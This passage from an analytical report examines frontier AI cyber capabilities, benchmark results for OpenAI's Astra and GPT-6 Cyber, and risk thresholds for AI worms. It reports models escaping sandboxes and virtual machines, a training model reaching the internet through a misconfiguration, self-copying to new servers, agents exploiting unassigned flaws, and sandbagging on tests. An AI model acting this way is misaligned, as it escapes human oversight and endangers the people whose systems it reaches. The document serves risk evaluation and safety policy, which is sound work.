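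In tests that used known tricks for getting round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% still matters to a persistent attacker. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in eight tries would be

1 − 0.915^8 ≈ 0.51.

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including filters separate from the model and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts. The figure is still a reason not to rely on refusals alone.

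It is debatable whether OpenAI kept its promise. The 2025 framework called for halting development until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra, and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls while still writing the rules. The company can reply that it had not yet confirmed the rating in August, and that by September it had described the safeguards and put them in place. But its *Frontier Governance Framework* cites as examples of caution cases where OpenAI treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. By that practice, the halt should have begun on 7 August.

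OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it did not do so. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was in progress and that most of the document dated from 2023. Six weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its new practices. It wanted to require structured, evidence-based arguments that a training run is safe, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but admitted that its own were not yet as rigorous.

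By the start of December 2026, OpenAI had apparently still not published the rewritten framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its release. It also commits the company to training frontier models without live internet access. These rules may be better than the old ones, but a post describing current practice is easier to change than a standard fixed in advance, and it gives outsiders less to hold the company to.

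The next long halt came after a model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet on 20 September, not because a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company has since built a control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That would give an escaping model much less time to copy itself, provided it was still running on OpenAI's machines.

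### A limit on general capability

OpenAI has since proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, which are not specific to hacking. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes the plan, which comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a limit, and at the first limit the criteria would focus on whether people could still monitor the model. The proposal does not specify who would enforce these requirements.

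As the main measure, OpenAI favours perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower perplexity. A limit based on perplexity is appealing because no one has to guess which dangerous skill will appear first. If hacking ability mostly comes with general progress, as developers' accounts of their own models suggest, the limit could cover a model with that ability before anyone had written a hacking test.

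Pachocki concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. The second weakness is serious for malware because a worm has to finish long tasks. A small model trained intensively to operate computers could have an unremarkable perplexity, stay below every limit in the proposal and still be able to run a worm.

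## What frontier-model cyber tests measure and what they found

OpenAI rated Astra and GPT-6 Cyber Critical after tests that left very different amounts of work to the model. In the easiest, the model solves a small puzzle with a known answer. In others, it starts from a flaw that somebody has already found, or has to take over a simulated company network. In the most realistic tests, the model attacks real software, and nobody knows beforehand whether there is a way in.

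These tests bear mainly on the first premise of the argument for a threat, that a generally capable model would have an intruder's skills. Some also bear on the fourth premise, about how quickly defenders could respond. None requires the model to install its weights on a machine it has broken into, so even a perfect score would not be direct evidence for the second premise.

### Short challenges

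The simplest capture-the-flag challenges hide a flag in a deliberately flawed program or website. Each takes only one or two skills and has a solution its author knows. OpenAI reported that its models' best score on such challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. By September 2026, the company had stopped using its own set of challenges and a test built on known flaws in web applications, because its models were solving almost everything. These tests can still show that a model lacks basic skills, but they no longer distinguish a good hacking model from a much better one.

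Another problem is that many tests use flaws already explained in public, so a model may be repeating something from its training text, as Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) notes. SRE-Bench avoids this by using 19 privately written programs. The model gets only the compiled files, without the source code a programmer would read, and has to work out what they do. OpenAI reports that, with four tries at each of 262 files, Astra solved 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 68.7%. Intruders need this skill because much commercial software comes without its source code.

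Irregular, the company that built the exercises in which Claude models attacked real organizations, also tests models for OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on the company's own short tasks, Astra succeeded every time at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for Sol, and every time at simulated network attacks, up from 94%. At evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%.

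The evasion score is one of the few results that bear directly on the fourth premise, and it suggests that Astra became better at breaking in without becoming better at hiding. That fits the idea that models learn to hack mostly from programming. A worm also has to stay hidden on one machine after another. If each new machine were as hard as Irregular's evasion tasks, the chance of going unnoticed on five in a row would be

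0.52^5 ≈ 0.04, or 4%.

The set has only 22 tasks, so the evasion score may depend on a handful of them. Many real networks have no one monitoring them, and a worm would not need to evade detection on those.

### Exploits for known flaws

Exploit tests begin after somebody has found a flaw. ExploitBench uses 41 of them, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw, the repair, and working copies of V8 from before and after it. It then has to turn the flaw into control over the program. Graders check for 16 abilities along the way, and the score is

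(1/41) × Σ *cᵢ*/16,

where *cᵢ* is the number of abilities the model showed on flaw *i* in any of five attempts. A model that gets V8 to run code of its choice receives all 16.

Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. Like the RepliBench scores, this result overstates reliability because it pools five attempts. A model that succeeded in half its attempts at each flaw would still get full credit on about 97% of the flaws on average, since 1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 0.97. OpenAI also suspects that Astra remembered some of the answers. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled and used a different one.

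OpenAI therefore assembled a second set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives Astra's score on the newer flaws as 39.0%. Memory may not explain the whole drop from 100%, because the two scores may measure different things. OpenAI describes the newer results in terms of how often the model ran its own code, which is harder than earning credit for partial progress. Astra still did much better than Sol. It also discovered two zero-days during the test and used them in its exploits, so the results partly reflect its ability to find unknown flaws.

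ExploitGym, the test given to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, is larger and stricter. It has 869 challenges drawn from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, which is the core of the Linux operating system. The model starts with the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It earns credit only if it runs code on a remote machine and retrieves a flag generated for that run, and a second model confirms that it used the intended flaw.

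On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4%, GPT-6 Cyber 48.5% and the older GPT-5.6 Cyber 32.1%, according to an account of GPT-6 Cyber's system card in the Italian-language Atom Heart Magazine. On a hardened version of the test, Astra's score fell to 29.7% and GPT-6 Cyber's to 36.9%. If both versions use the same flaws, the extra protection stopped about 30% of the attacks that Astra could otherwise carry out and about 24% of GPT-6 Cyber's.

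A worm can spread through an already known flaw, as WannaCry did. A model that can produce an exploit soon after a flaw becomes public gives defenders less time to install the patch, so these results are relevant to the fourth premise as well as the first.

The kind of flaw also matters, because a worm needs one it can reach over a network without anyone's help, and an attack on V8 normally requires someone to open a web page. RemoteExploitBench comes closer to testing for the flaws a worm needs. Its targets include GitLab, PostgreSQL and Jenkins, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. Companies run all three on servers. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) adds that it failed at only one, which implies a set of about 20. Astra refused every task, even with the wider permissions that OpenAI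 gives to approved defenders, so the test doesn't show how much better GPT-6 Cyber is than Astra.

### Attacks on whole networks

An exploit may get an intruder into one machine, but the data or controls the intruder wants are often on another. A cyber range tests whether a model can plan a route between machines and recover when a step fails. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over completely. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, and a later version finished in six of ten. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in seven of ten.

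As with self-copying, small gains at each step multiply over a long attack. If every step were equally difficult and the model had one try at each, finishing 20% of attempts would require a success rate per step of

0.2^(1/32) ≈ 95.1%,

and finishing 70% would require about 98.9%. Under those assumptions, a model that became four points more reliable at each step would complete more than three times as many attacks. Real steps vary in difficulty and models can try again, and ten attempts are too few to measure either model's rate precisely.

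AISI built a route into The Last Ones. In December 2026, it published results from Zero Energy, a harder range with no planted route. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of GPT-6 Astra, took over the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it could finish, and an unrelated fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median cost of a successful run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

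A set-up error gave the models more access to the internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. The results are therefore good evidence that Astra can move through a network on its own once it is inside, but weaker evidence that it could get in. AISI plans to run separate tests starting from inside and outside the network.

The error matters less for a worm than for most attackers. Once a worm like NotPetya has infected one office computer, it is in roughly the position Astra started from. The worm would still have to avoid or outpace a security team, which AISI lists among the remaining obstacles between its results and a real attack.

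Irregular's CyScenarioBench also tests long operations, but it counts a scenario as solved if the model succeeds at least once. In September, Astra solved nine of ten scenarios, with an average success rate of 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. In the November results reported by Atom Heart Magazine, Astra solved eight of eleven and GPT-6 Cyber solved all eleven. Astra probably solved fewer in November because Irregular had changed the scenarios or because the model, by chance, failed at some it had solved before, which is quite possible at a 59% success rate. The count of solved scenarios is a poor measure of what a worm could do in a single attempt on each target.

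Industrial systems add another difficulty because their equipment differs from office equipment. Rob T. Lee of Dragos, a company that protects such systems, told Help Net Security that the company put a model on a mock power plant and "told it almost nothing". The model distinguished the plant's control equipment from its ordinary computers. It then found two zero-days in software that manages data for protective relays, the devices that cut the power during a fault. The flaws exposed the relays' settings, but Lee did not claim that the model had taken control of the relays.

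### Searches for unknown flaws

Irregular's FrontierCyber leaves the most work to the model. The targets are real phones, databases, hosted services and networks with their normal defences in place, and Irregular plants no flaws and gives no hints. The model gets a goal and a starting point, and succeeds if it recovers a hidden flag or puts the system into a specified state. Irregular also hides tripwires that reveal partial progress. For example, it installs an app with a unique name on a phone. If a model that should be confined to the phone's browser mentions that name in its reasoning, it has probably got past the browser's limits.

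Irregular predicts the difficulty of an unsolved target from factors such as how many people have already examined the software and how many steps an attack would need. In September, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

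Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the predictions are an unreliable guide to what is difficult for models. The Elite challenges do seem to be harder. Astra failed all seven, which would happen only about 3% of the time if it had a 39% chance of solving each one.

By November, FrontierCyber had 288 challenges. Astra solved 96 of them, and GPT-6 Cyber solved 90 but none of the 15 hardest, according to Atom Heart Magazine. Astra's share fell from 38% to 33%, but this doesn't mean it became less capable, because results from different versions of the benchmark are not comparable. Irregular uses a fixed set of challenges and software versions for each evaluation.

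The comparison between the two models in November is fairer, and a difference of six challenges could easily be chance. OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Cyber specifically for security research, but surprisingly, it did no better than Astra on the most realistic test. On SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can find known flaws in browser code, GPT-6 Cyber scored 87.0% and Astra scored 85.4%. Its lead was larger in a test on websites whose source code it couldn't see, where it found 40.3% of the flaws and Astra found 32%.

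Missing 60% of a website's flaws sounds like failure, and for a defender it would be. An attacker needs only one that works. If a site had three flaws and the model had an independent 40.3% chance of finding each, it would find at least one

1 − 0.597^3 ≈ 79%

of the time, although it would still have to exploit what it found.

Zero-days also vary widely in what they let an attacker do. One that Astra found on a phone let an app that could read text messages also change or delete them. Another let Astra run code in a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, which normally keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get through the sandbox.

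The discovered flaw closest to what a worm needs was in a widely used open-source database. An attacker who could reach the database server over a network could use the flaw to run commands on it, but only with the database program's limited permissions. A worm might therefore need another flaw to take full control of the machine.

### Nine hundred and forty-eight ways to take over Linux

In mid-October, OpenAI found hundreds of flaws that could serve as that second step. They allow local privilege escalation, in which someone with limited access to a machine gains full control of it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the search. One group of agents picked out the security-relevant parts of the Linux kernel that an ordinary user can reach, about 7% of the code. A second group searched those parts and found 2,308 possible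 flaws within 12 hours. Other agents reproduced 1,724 of them in isolated virtual machines, and exploit-writing agents then tried to write exploits for the most promising.

The model produced working exploits for 948 distinct flaws at a cost of about $1.2 million, or $1,279 each. OpenAI later identified it as GPT-6 Cyber. CNA reports that 588 of the flaws were previously unknown. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had produced 166 exploits for $513,690 with the same system, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI: su IA encontró 948 exploits de privilegios en Linux*. That is about $3,095 each, so the cost per exploit fell by nearly 60% in three months.

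In an early run, human reviewers found that in 20 of the 200 successes the agents claimed, the agents had reached full control through a different zero-day from the one assigned. OpenAI added an independent check to exclude such cases, much as ExploitGym does. Excluding them is right for measuring skill at a given task but too strict for measuring danger, because the owner loses control of the machine whichever flaw the agent uses.

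The targets ran ordinary desktop Linux with its standard protections on, which made the test more realistic than one with planted flaws but less demanding than one against a hardened system. None of the 948 exploits would get a worm into a machine, but they would help a worm that had already entered with a stolen password, as NotPetya did, to take full control. Enter.co quotes OpenAI's conclusion that a limited account on a system without the latest patches should count as full control if the attacker is well resourced.

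Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars* reports that OpenAI also expects models weaker than the best may be able to write exploits for publicly disclosed flaws within a few years. For a worm, this could matter more than the ability to find zero-days, because a powerful model could find the flaw and a model small enough to run on compromised machines could then write the exploit.

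OpenAI's researchers also used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classified as high severity. International Business Times cautions that independent verification of the model's results is limited. That is true of most of the benchmark scores, but the Firefox flaws have some outside support. Playtech.ro's *OpenAI a creat un AI atât de periculos* points out that Mozilla, in its security bulletin for Firefox 159, credits OpenAI's researchers with finding several of the flaws it fixed. A working attack takes much more than finding a serious flaw, and OpenAI has not claimed to have written exploits for all 81.

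### A Critical rating without beating the hardest targets

Both of OpenAI's conditions for rating a model Critical involve hardened systems. Irregular observed no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target in September, and GPT-6 Cyber did not carry one out in November either, so neither model appears to warrant the rating.

OpenAI bases its answer mainly on tests by its own experts. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents, called subagents, to work on parts of the task. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but not suggest ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. The experts then asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.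 When the browser opened a file Astra had prepared, the attack escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In a separate test, Astra found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to take full control from an ordinary account within 12 hours.

These results are compatible with Irregular's. A model can defeat many hardened systems but not the hardest ones, and "fully hardened" is presumably a stricter standard than "hardened". The conditions also differed, since Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet and OpenAI's experts let Astra work for more than a day with a large team of subagents. OpenAI treats every test as a lower bound on ability, so one success by a well-equipped model counts for more than a failure elsewhere. This rule is sensible for a safety test because a determined attacker would also keep trying.

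The word "many" is harder to justify. The first condition requires working zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI has described two such successes in detail. It can also cite Sandbox Bench, an internal test on software like that in its own systems, where Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and Sol broke one. All but one of the flaws in that test were zero-days. But OpenAI says its security does not depend on this software, because stronger barriers surround it. Irregular reported more zero-days, but none were in a fully hardened system.

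The second condition, a new strategy carried out from only a broad goal, fits the evidence better because it doesn't require many successes. In the browser test, Astra had little more than a goal and the means to pursue it. Compromising a browser in a laboratory is only part of a cyberattack, but Astra later demonstrated some of the rest in Zero Energy, where it crossed a whole network with no known route. AISI called that network hardened, but the term covers a wide range of protection levels, and Mathur describes the network as a weakly defended one with stronger controls added.

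OpenAI has not stated which condition it relied on. Its summary, that Astra can exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", resembles the first condition, but "well-protected" is a looser standard than "hardened", and the summary leaves out the requirement that the systems be critical. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, used almost the same words as the summary when speaking to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

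OpenAI rated the previous generation's GPT-5.6 Cyber only High, even though its researchers had used the model to find two unknown flaws in V8 that could be combined to escape a sandbox. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026) describes this as an escape from the browser's sandbox. OpenAI describes it as an escape from the heap sandbox, an inner barrier within V8, which would leave the attacker still confined by the browser. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the lack of autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets as the reason the GPT-5.6 models stayed below Critical. Astra got all the way from a web page to the computer without expert guidance, which probably contributed more to its Critical rating than any benchmark score.

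OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber from a model already rated Critical and trained it to be better at the same work, so a lower rating would have needed strong evidence. Later evidence counts against a lower rating. Help Net Security reports that in controlled tests, agents running on GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models escaped from isolated virtual machines and ran code on the host computers. Cloud companies rely on that kind of barrier to keep one customer's programs away from another's.

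OpenAI's list of catastrophic scenarios for Astra includes an exploit that could let a worm spread through a widely used system. The attacks that led to the rating would not have been enough for a worm, because the browser attack needed somebody to open a file and the operating-system attack needed an account on the machine. Irregular's database flaw came closer, because an attacker could use it over a network, but Irregular did not test whether Astra could spread from one database server to the next.

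## From a test score to a judgement of threat

OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra is based on what the model did under test conditions. Judging whether a model is a direct cyber threat also requires knowing who can get hold of it, what would trigger it, how many real machines it would work on, how fast defenders would react and how much damage it would do before then. Hacking tests measure skill, so most of these other factors are left to judgement.

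*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of such tests, warns that their results share no common scale and are not estimates of the probability of a real incident. It cites AISI's finding that success on apprentice-level security tasks rose from roughly 10% to 50% in two years. The 50% applies only to AISI's tasks, so it is not an amateur criminal's chance of breaking into a company.

### Why scores err in both directions

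A planted flaw can inflate a score because it guarantees a way in, and a published flaw can do so because the model may remember or look up a solution. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) uses vulnerabilities that researchers attested had no published solutions. It also scores attack, repair and subsequent attacks separately, which is sensible because the defender may be using the same model as the attacker.

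Most tests have nobody defending the target. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) partly addresses this by running protective software on the machines. The AI systems it tested could break into real web applications and adapt their attacks to that software, but the researchers judged them "not yet reliable autonomous attackers". Astra's record on Zero Energy, published six months later, suggests that this judgement is out of date for the best models, although the Zero Energy range had no security team to evade.

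If a model is tested with its safeguards switched off, its score overstates what an ordinary customer could do with it, but is a fair guide to what a thief could do with stolen weights.

Scores can also be too low. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outsiders have reportedly used better harnesses to get more hacking ability out of some models than tests had found before release. The report adds that a model may fail at something a person could easily handle. A criminal who stepped in for a minute might then complete an attack that the model had failed in testing. Tight limits on each attempt also lower scores. AISI's time-horizon tests stopped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, whereas OpenAI's experts let Astra and its subagents work on one browser for 29 hours.

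A model that recognises a test may hide its ability, which researchers call sandbagging, so its capability score may be too low. If the model attacks because it believes the target is fake, its propensity score may be too high.

There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, and a tester can't correct for them without deciding which danger the test is about. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) considers a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source code. It argues that a test can suit that scenario without covering the whole risk of cyber misuse, if it is specific and realistic enough. By the same reasoning, ExploitGym is a reasonable test of whether a model can write exploits but a poor test of whether it could run a worm. Palisade's experiment suits the worm scenario much better because it went from break-in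 to working copy, even though its targets were easier.

### Limits on ability and limits on harm

A rule that forbids the release of any model able to write zero-day exploits is a capability threshold. A risk threshold instead limits the likelihood and size of the harm, for example by forbidding the release of a model that raises the annual chance of a billion-dollar attack by more than 0.1 percentage points.

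A model's ability does not by itself determine how much risk it poses. If a company keeps a model behind an API and a thief posts a copy online, both copies have the same ability, but the stolen one is much riskier. Risk also falls when computer owners patch their systems and rises when someone publishes a better harness, even though the model hasn't changed.

People care about harm, so a risk threshold is the better guide in principle. But a model's abilities are easier to evaluate than its risk, which is the practical reason *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives for using capability thresholds. The paper also suggests using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable and then work out which abilities would create more risk than that.

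Few companies have taken the first step of defining their risk tolerance, the most risk they are willing to accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers, and all twelve got less than 25% on this criterion. Many of the thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. OpenAI defines severe harm in deaths and dollars, but a risk threshold also needs a probability, and OpenAI's definition doesn't give one.

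### An estimate with invented numbers

Three invented numbers are enough for a simple risk estimate. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that somebody releases an AI worm and a 20% chance that a released worm keeps spreading instead of dying out. Suppose also that a worm that keeps spreading does $10 billion of damage, about what NotPetya cost, and that one that dies out does none. The expected loss is

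0.05 × 0.20 × $10 billion = $100 million a year.

In this example, 99 years in 100 pass without an outbreak and the other costs $10 billion, so no single year would look like that average. The table shows the effect of tripling one input.

| Invented case | Release in a year | Spread sustains itself | Damage | Yearly chance of an outbreak | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 20% | $10 billion | 1% | $100 million |
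| Release more likely | 15% | 20% | $10 billion | 3% | $300 million |
| Spread more likely | 5% | 60% | $10 billion | 3% | $300 million |
| Damage greater | 5% | 20% | $30 billion | 1% | $300 million |

Tripling any one of the three inputs triples the expected loss, so all three changes would count equally under a threshold based on expected loss. Only the increase in damage would matter under a threshold based on the chance of losing more than $20 billion. The better choice depends on whether a society could absorb several moderate disasters more easily than one very large one.

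Errors in the three inputs also multiply. If each input could be three times too high or too low, the true expected loss could be anywhere from $3.7 million to $2.7 billion a year. A hacking score narrows this range only a little, because it helps estimate only the 20% figure, which also depends on how many suitable machines exist and how soon defenders react.

Even so, the estimate can show how much a safeguard would reduce the expected loss, which a capability threshold can't. If checks on users prevented three out of four releases, the expected loss would fall from $100 million to $25 million. If the worm ran on an open-weight model, there would be no provider to check users, and the expected loss would stay at $100 million.

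### Replacing single numbers with a network

Multiplying three numbers hides the reasons behind them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables, called nodes, with arrows showing which nodes influence which. Each node has several possible states, each with a probability. When new evidence changes one probability, the network recalculates the others.

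The proposal grew out of dissatisfaction with the thresholds that companies use. Jackson and colleagues object that a model counts as either above the threshold or below it, with no probabilities in between, and that words such as "meaningful" and "reasonably" have no fixed meaning. They also point out that many companies compare a new model with earlier AI models rather than with a world without AI, so the risk can rise gradually with each release.

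Their example is a network for phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or other access. Its nodes include the AI's command of language and the quality of email filtering, and the final node is whether an employee opens a malicious email. The inputs would be test scores, experts' attempts to get round a model's safeguards, threat reports, past incidents and expert opinion, with more weight for experts who are more confident. A network for a whole threshold could output a probability for each of four levels of risk: Low, Medium, High and Intolerable.

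The phishing network is only an illustration and yields no overall risk figure, but a smaller one shows how the calculation works. In one experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite, 54% of people clicked on phishing messages from an automated AI system, compared with 12% for traditional ones. Suppose that 60% of a criminal's messages are as good as the AI system's and that filters let through 20% of all messages, good or bad. Both of these numbers are invented. The chance that a message gets a click is then

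0.20 × (0.60 × 0.54 + 0.40 × 0.12) ≈ 7.4%.

If better models raised the share of good messages from 60% to 90%, the chance would rise to about 10%. If instead better filters let through 10% of messages rather than 20%, the chance would fall to 3.7%. The network can also be used to reason from effect to cause. Once somebody has clicked, the probability that the message was good rises from 60% to 87%, since good messages account for 0.324 of the 0.372 in the brackets.

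Jackson and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis, which means changing one input at a time to see how far the result moves, to find out which ability or defence matters most. However, they do not run it on their own network. They also concede that no standard method exists for turning a test result into a probability. This is a serious gap, because it leaves the network dependent on expert opinion where it is supposed to use test scores.

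A network could still help in thinking about a worm, because one node can influence several others. For example, a better harness makes a worm more likely both to break in and to finish copying itself. Someone who estimated the two chances separately could easily miss that they rise together.

### Nine estimates of AI-assisted attacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did put numbers into Bayesian networks. They built nine, for attacks that range from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each one estimates

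expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances at each of its stages. To find out how AI changes these factors, the researchers asked experts what it would mean for criminals if a model could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Nine human experts answered for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different experts.

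With the best AI of late 2025, the estimated loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, ransomware against large companies and state espionage. The simulated experts' explanation for the fall was that AI tools of the time might hinder a skilled attacker, which is possible. But Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts' ranges were often narrower than the baseline's. Narrowing a range lowers its average when the original includes a few very large losses, so part of the fall may come from the method.

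The results were very sensitive to who supplied the inputs. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts predicted a much larger increase in risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. Yet the two groups nearly agreed about the chances of success, where the simulated experts were within 6% of the humans on average. They disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, for which the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. If all three quantities in the formula were 70% too low, the product would be too small by a factor of

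1 ÷ 0.3^3 ≈ 37.

The inputs that hacking tests bear on most directly therefore caused the least disagreement. A better test would not have settled how many criminals would use the model or how much damage they would do.

None of the nine scenarios is a worm that spreads by itself, and the method would need changes to cover one. It starts from how often an attack happens without AI and estimates how much AI adds. For a new kind of attack, the starting figure is zero, and multiplying it gives zero however much AI helps. The networks also leave out defenders' responses, assume that attackers can get round any safeguards, and handle rare, extreme losses poorly. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, which seems right, although their finding about where experts disagree doesn't depend on them.

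### Setting the limit before the harm

Even with a precise estimate of the risk, people would still have to decide how much is too much. Raman, Madkour and colleagues argue in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that governments and developers should agree on which risks they will not accept, defined by likelihood and severity, before anyone builds a model that poses them. Their main reason is that some harms are too large to learn from by trial and error. Data on such harms will always be scarce, so they call for thresholds that are "good, not perfect" and err on the side of safety.

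Raman and colleagues would leave a margin by setting the threshold where the added risk becomes substantial, before it becomes severe. They accept that self-replication could be a red line, but would put the threshold several levels earlier. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself to a new server in a third of its runs, would probably already have crossed such a threshold.

They want an even wider margin for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release. They also warn against judging each open-weight release by how much it adds to the last, since many small increases could add up to a large one. Developers would have to show that a model is safe enough, and governments would help set that standard.

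An early threshold will also stop or delay some harmless models. Raman and colleagues partly answer this objection by saying that a merely detectable increase in ability should not count as intolerable, and that crossing a threshold may call for managing the risk more closely without halting development. They are less helpful on where to set a threshold, because their samples contain placeholders such as "x%". Their cyber threshold also refers to "sufficient expertise and ingenuity", the kind of vague wording that the same Berkeley group criticised a year later.

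They also suggest that the line could come later for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because patching software is easier than protecting people from a disease. This is reasonable for a single exploit but less convincing for an AI worm, which can look for another way in after its victims have installed the patch.

### What "cannot rule out" should justify

Somebody still has to decide how strong the evidence must be. OpenAI set a low bar in August 2026. It wrote that it had reached its conclusion about Astra the night before, based on evaluations from the previous few days and experts' assessments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stresses that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. Eleven days later, OpenAI was still calling the evidence preliminary, though by then it had already paused some of the work.

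The opposite standard would require demonstrated harm before anyone restricted a model. This would protect useful work from speculation. Acting too early does hold up such work. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese of OpenAI acknowledges that staff cannot continue their work until their training runs meet the stricter requirements.

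Delay can also hurt people outside the company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI could give defenders an advantage before attackers have equally good models. Withholding a model from defenders uses up some of that time. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument, but its model found hundreds of Linux flaws, which suggests that the benefit is real.

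If acting too late lets a worm loose, the harm could be much larger and impossible to reverse. Harm may also be hard to attribute to AI, so waiting for proof before acting could allow a good deal of it to happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that incident reports rarely show with confidence whether AI was responsible. Jackson and colleagues cite a 311% rise in phishing attacks between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025, but that period began more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so the figure can't show how much AI contributed.

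A simple rule for balancing the two errors is to take a precaution when

*p* > *C* ÷ *L*,

where *p* is the probability that the threat is real, *C* is the cost of the precaution and *L* is the loss it would prevent if the threat is real. To use invented numbers again, a pause that costs $50 million and would prevent a $10 billion loss is worthwhile if the threat has more than a 0.5% chance of being real. If the pause also left defenders without a tool worth $2 billion to them, the probability would have to exceed 20.5%.

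"Cannot rule out" is compatible with *p* being 1% or 90%, and a company that had run no tests could truthfully say it about any model. Raman and colleagues offer a more precise version, in which a developer checks whether the top of the plausible range, not just the average, is below the threshold. To rule out a success rate above 5% at self-copying, for example, a developer would need about 60 failed runs in a row. If the range overlaps the threshold, they recommend more testing.

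The standard of evidence should also depend on whether the decision is reversible. Weak evidence was enough for OpenAI's pause because the company could lift it once it knew more. It confirmed the Critical rating 25 days after its first announcement. Releasing a model's weights is permanent, so the developer should have to show that the risk is acceptable, and a developer that "cannot rule out" a danger has a good reason to wait. Requiring demonstrated harm is more suitable for punishing a company than for deciding whether to take precautions.

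### Three models and the four premises

The table applies the four premises of the threat argument to three systems: a frontier model that a company hosts for the public, a cyber model that a company hosts for vetted users, and an open-weight model with 27 billion weights in a harness built for spreading.

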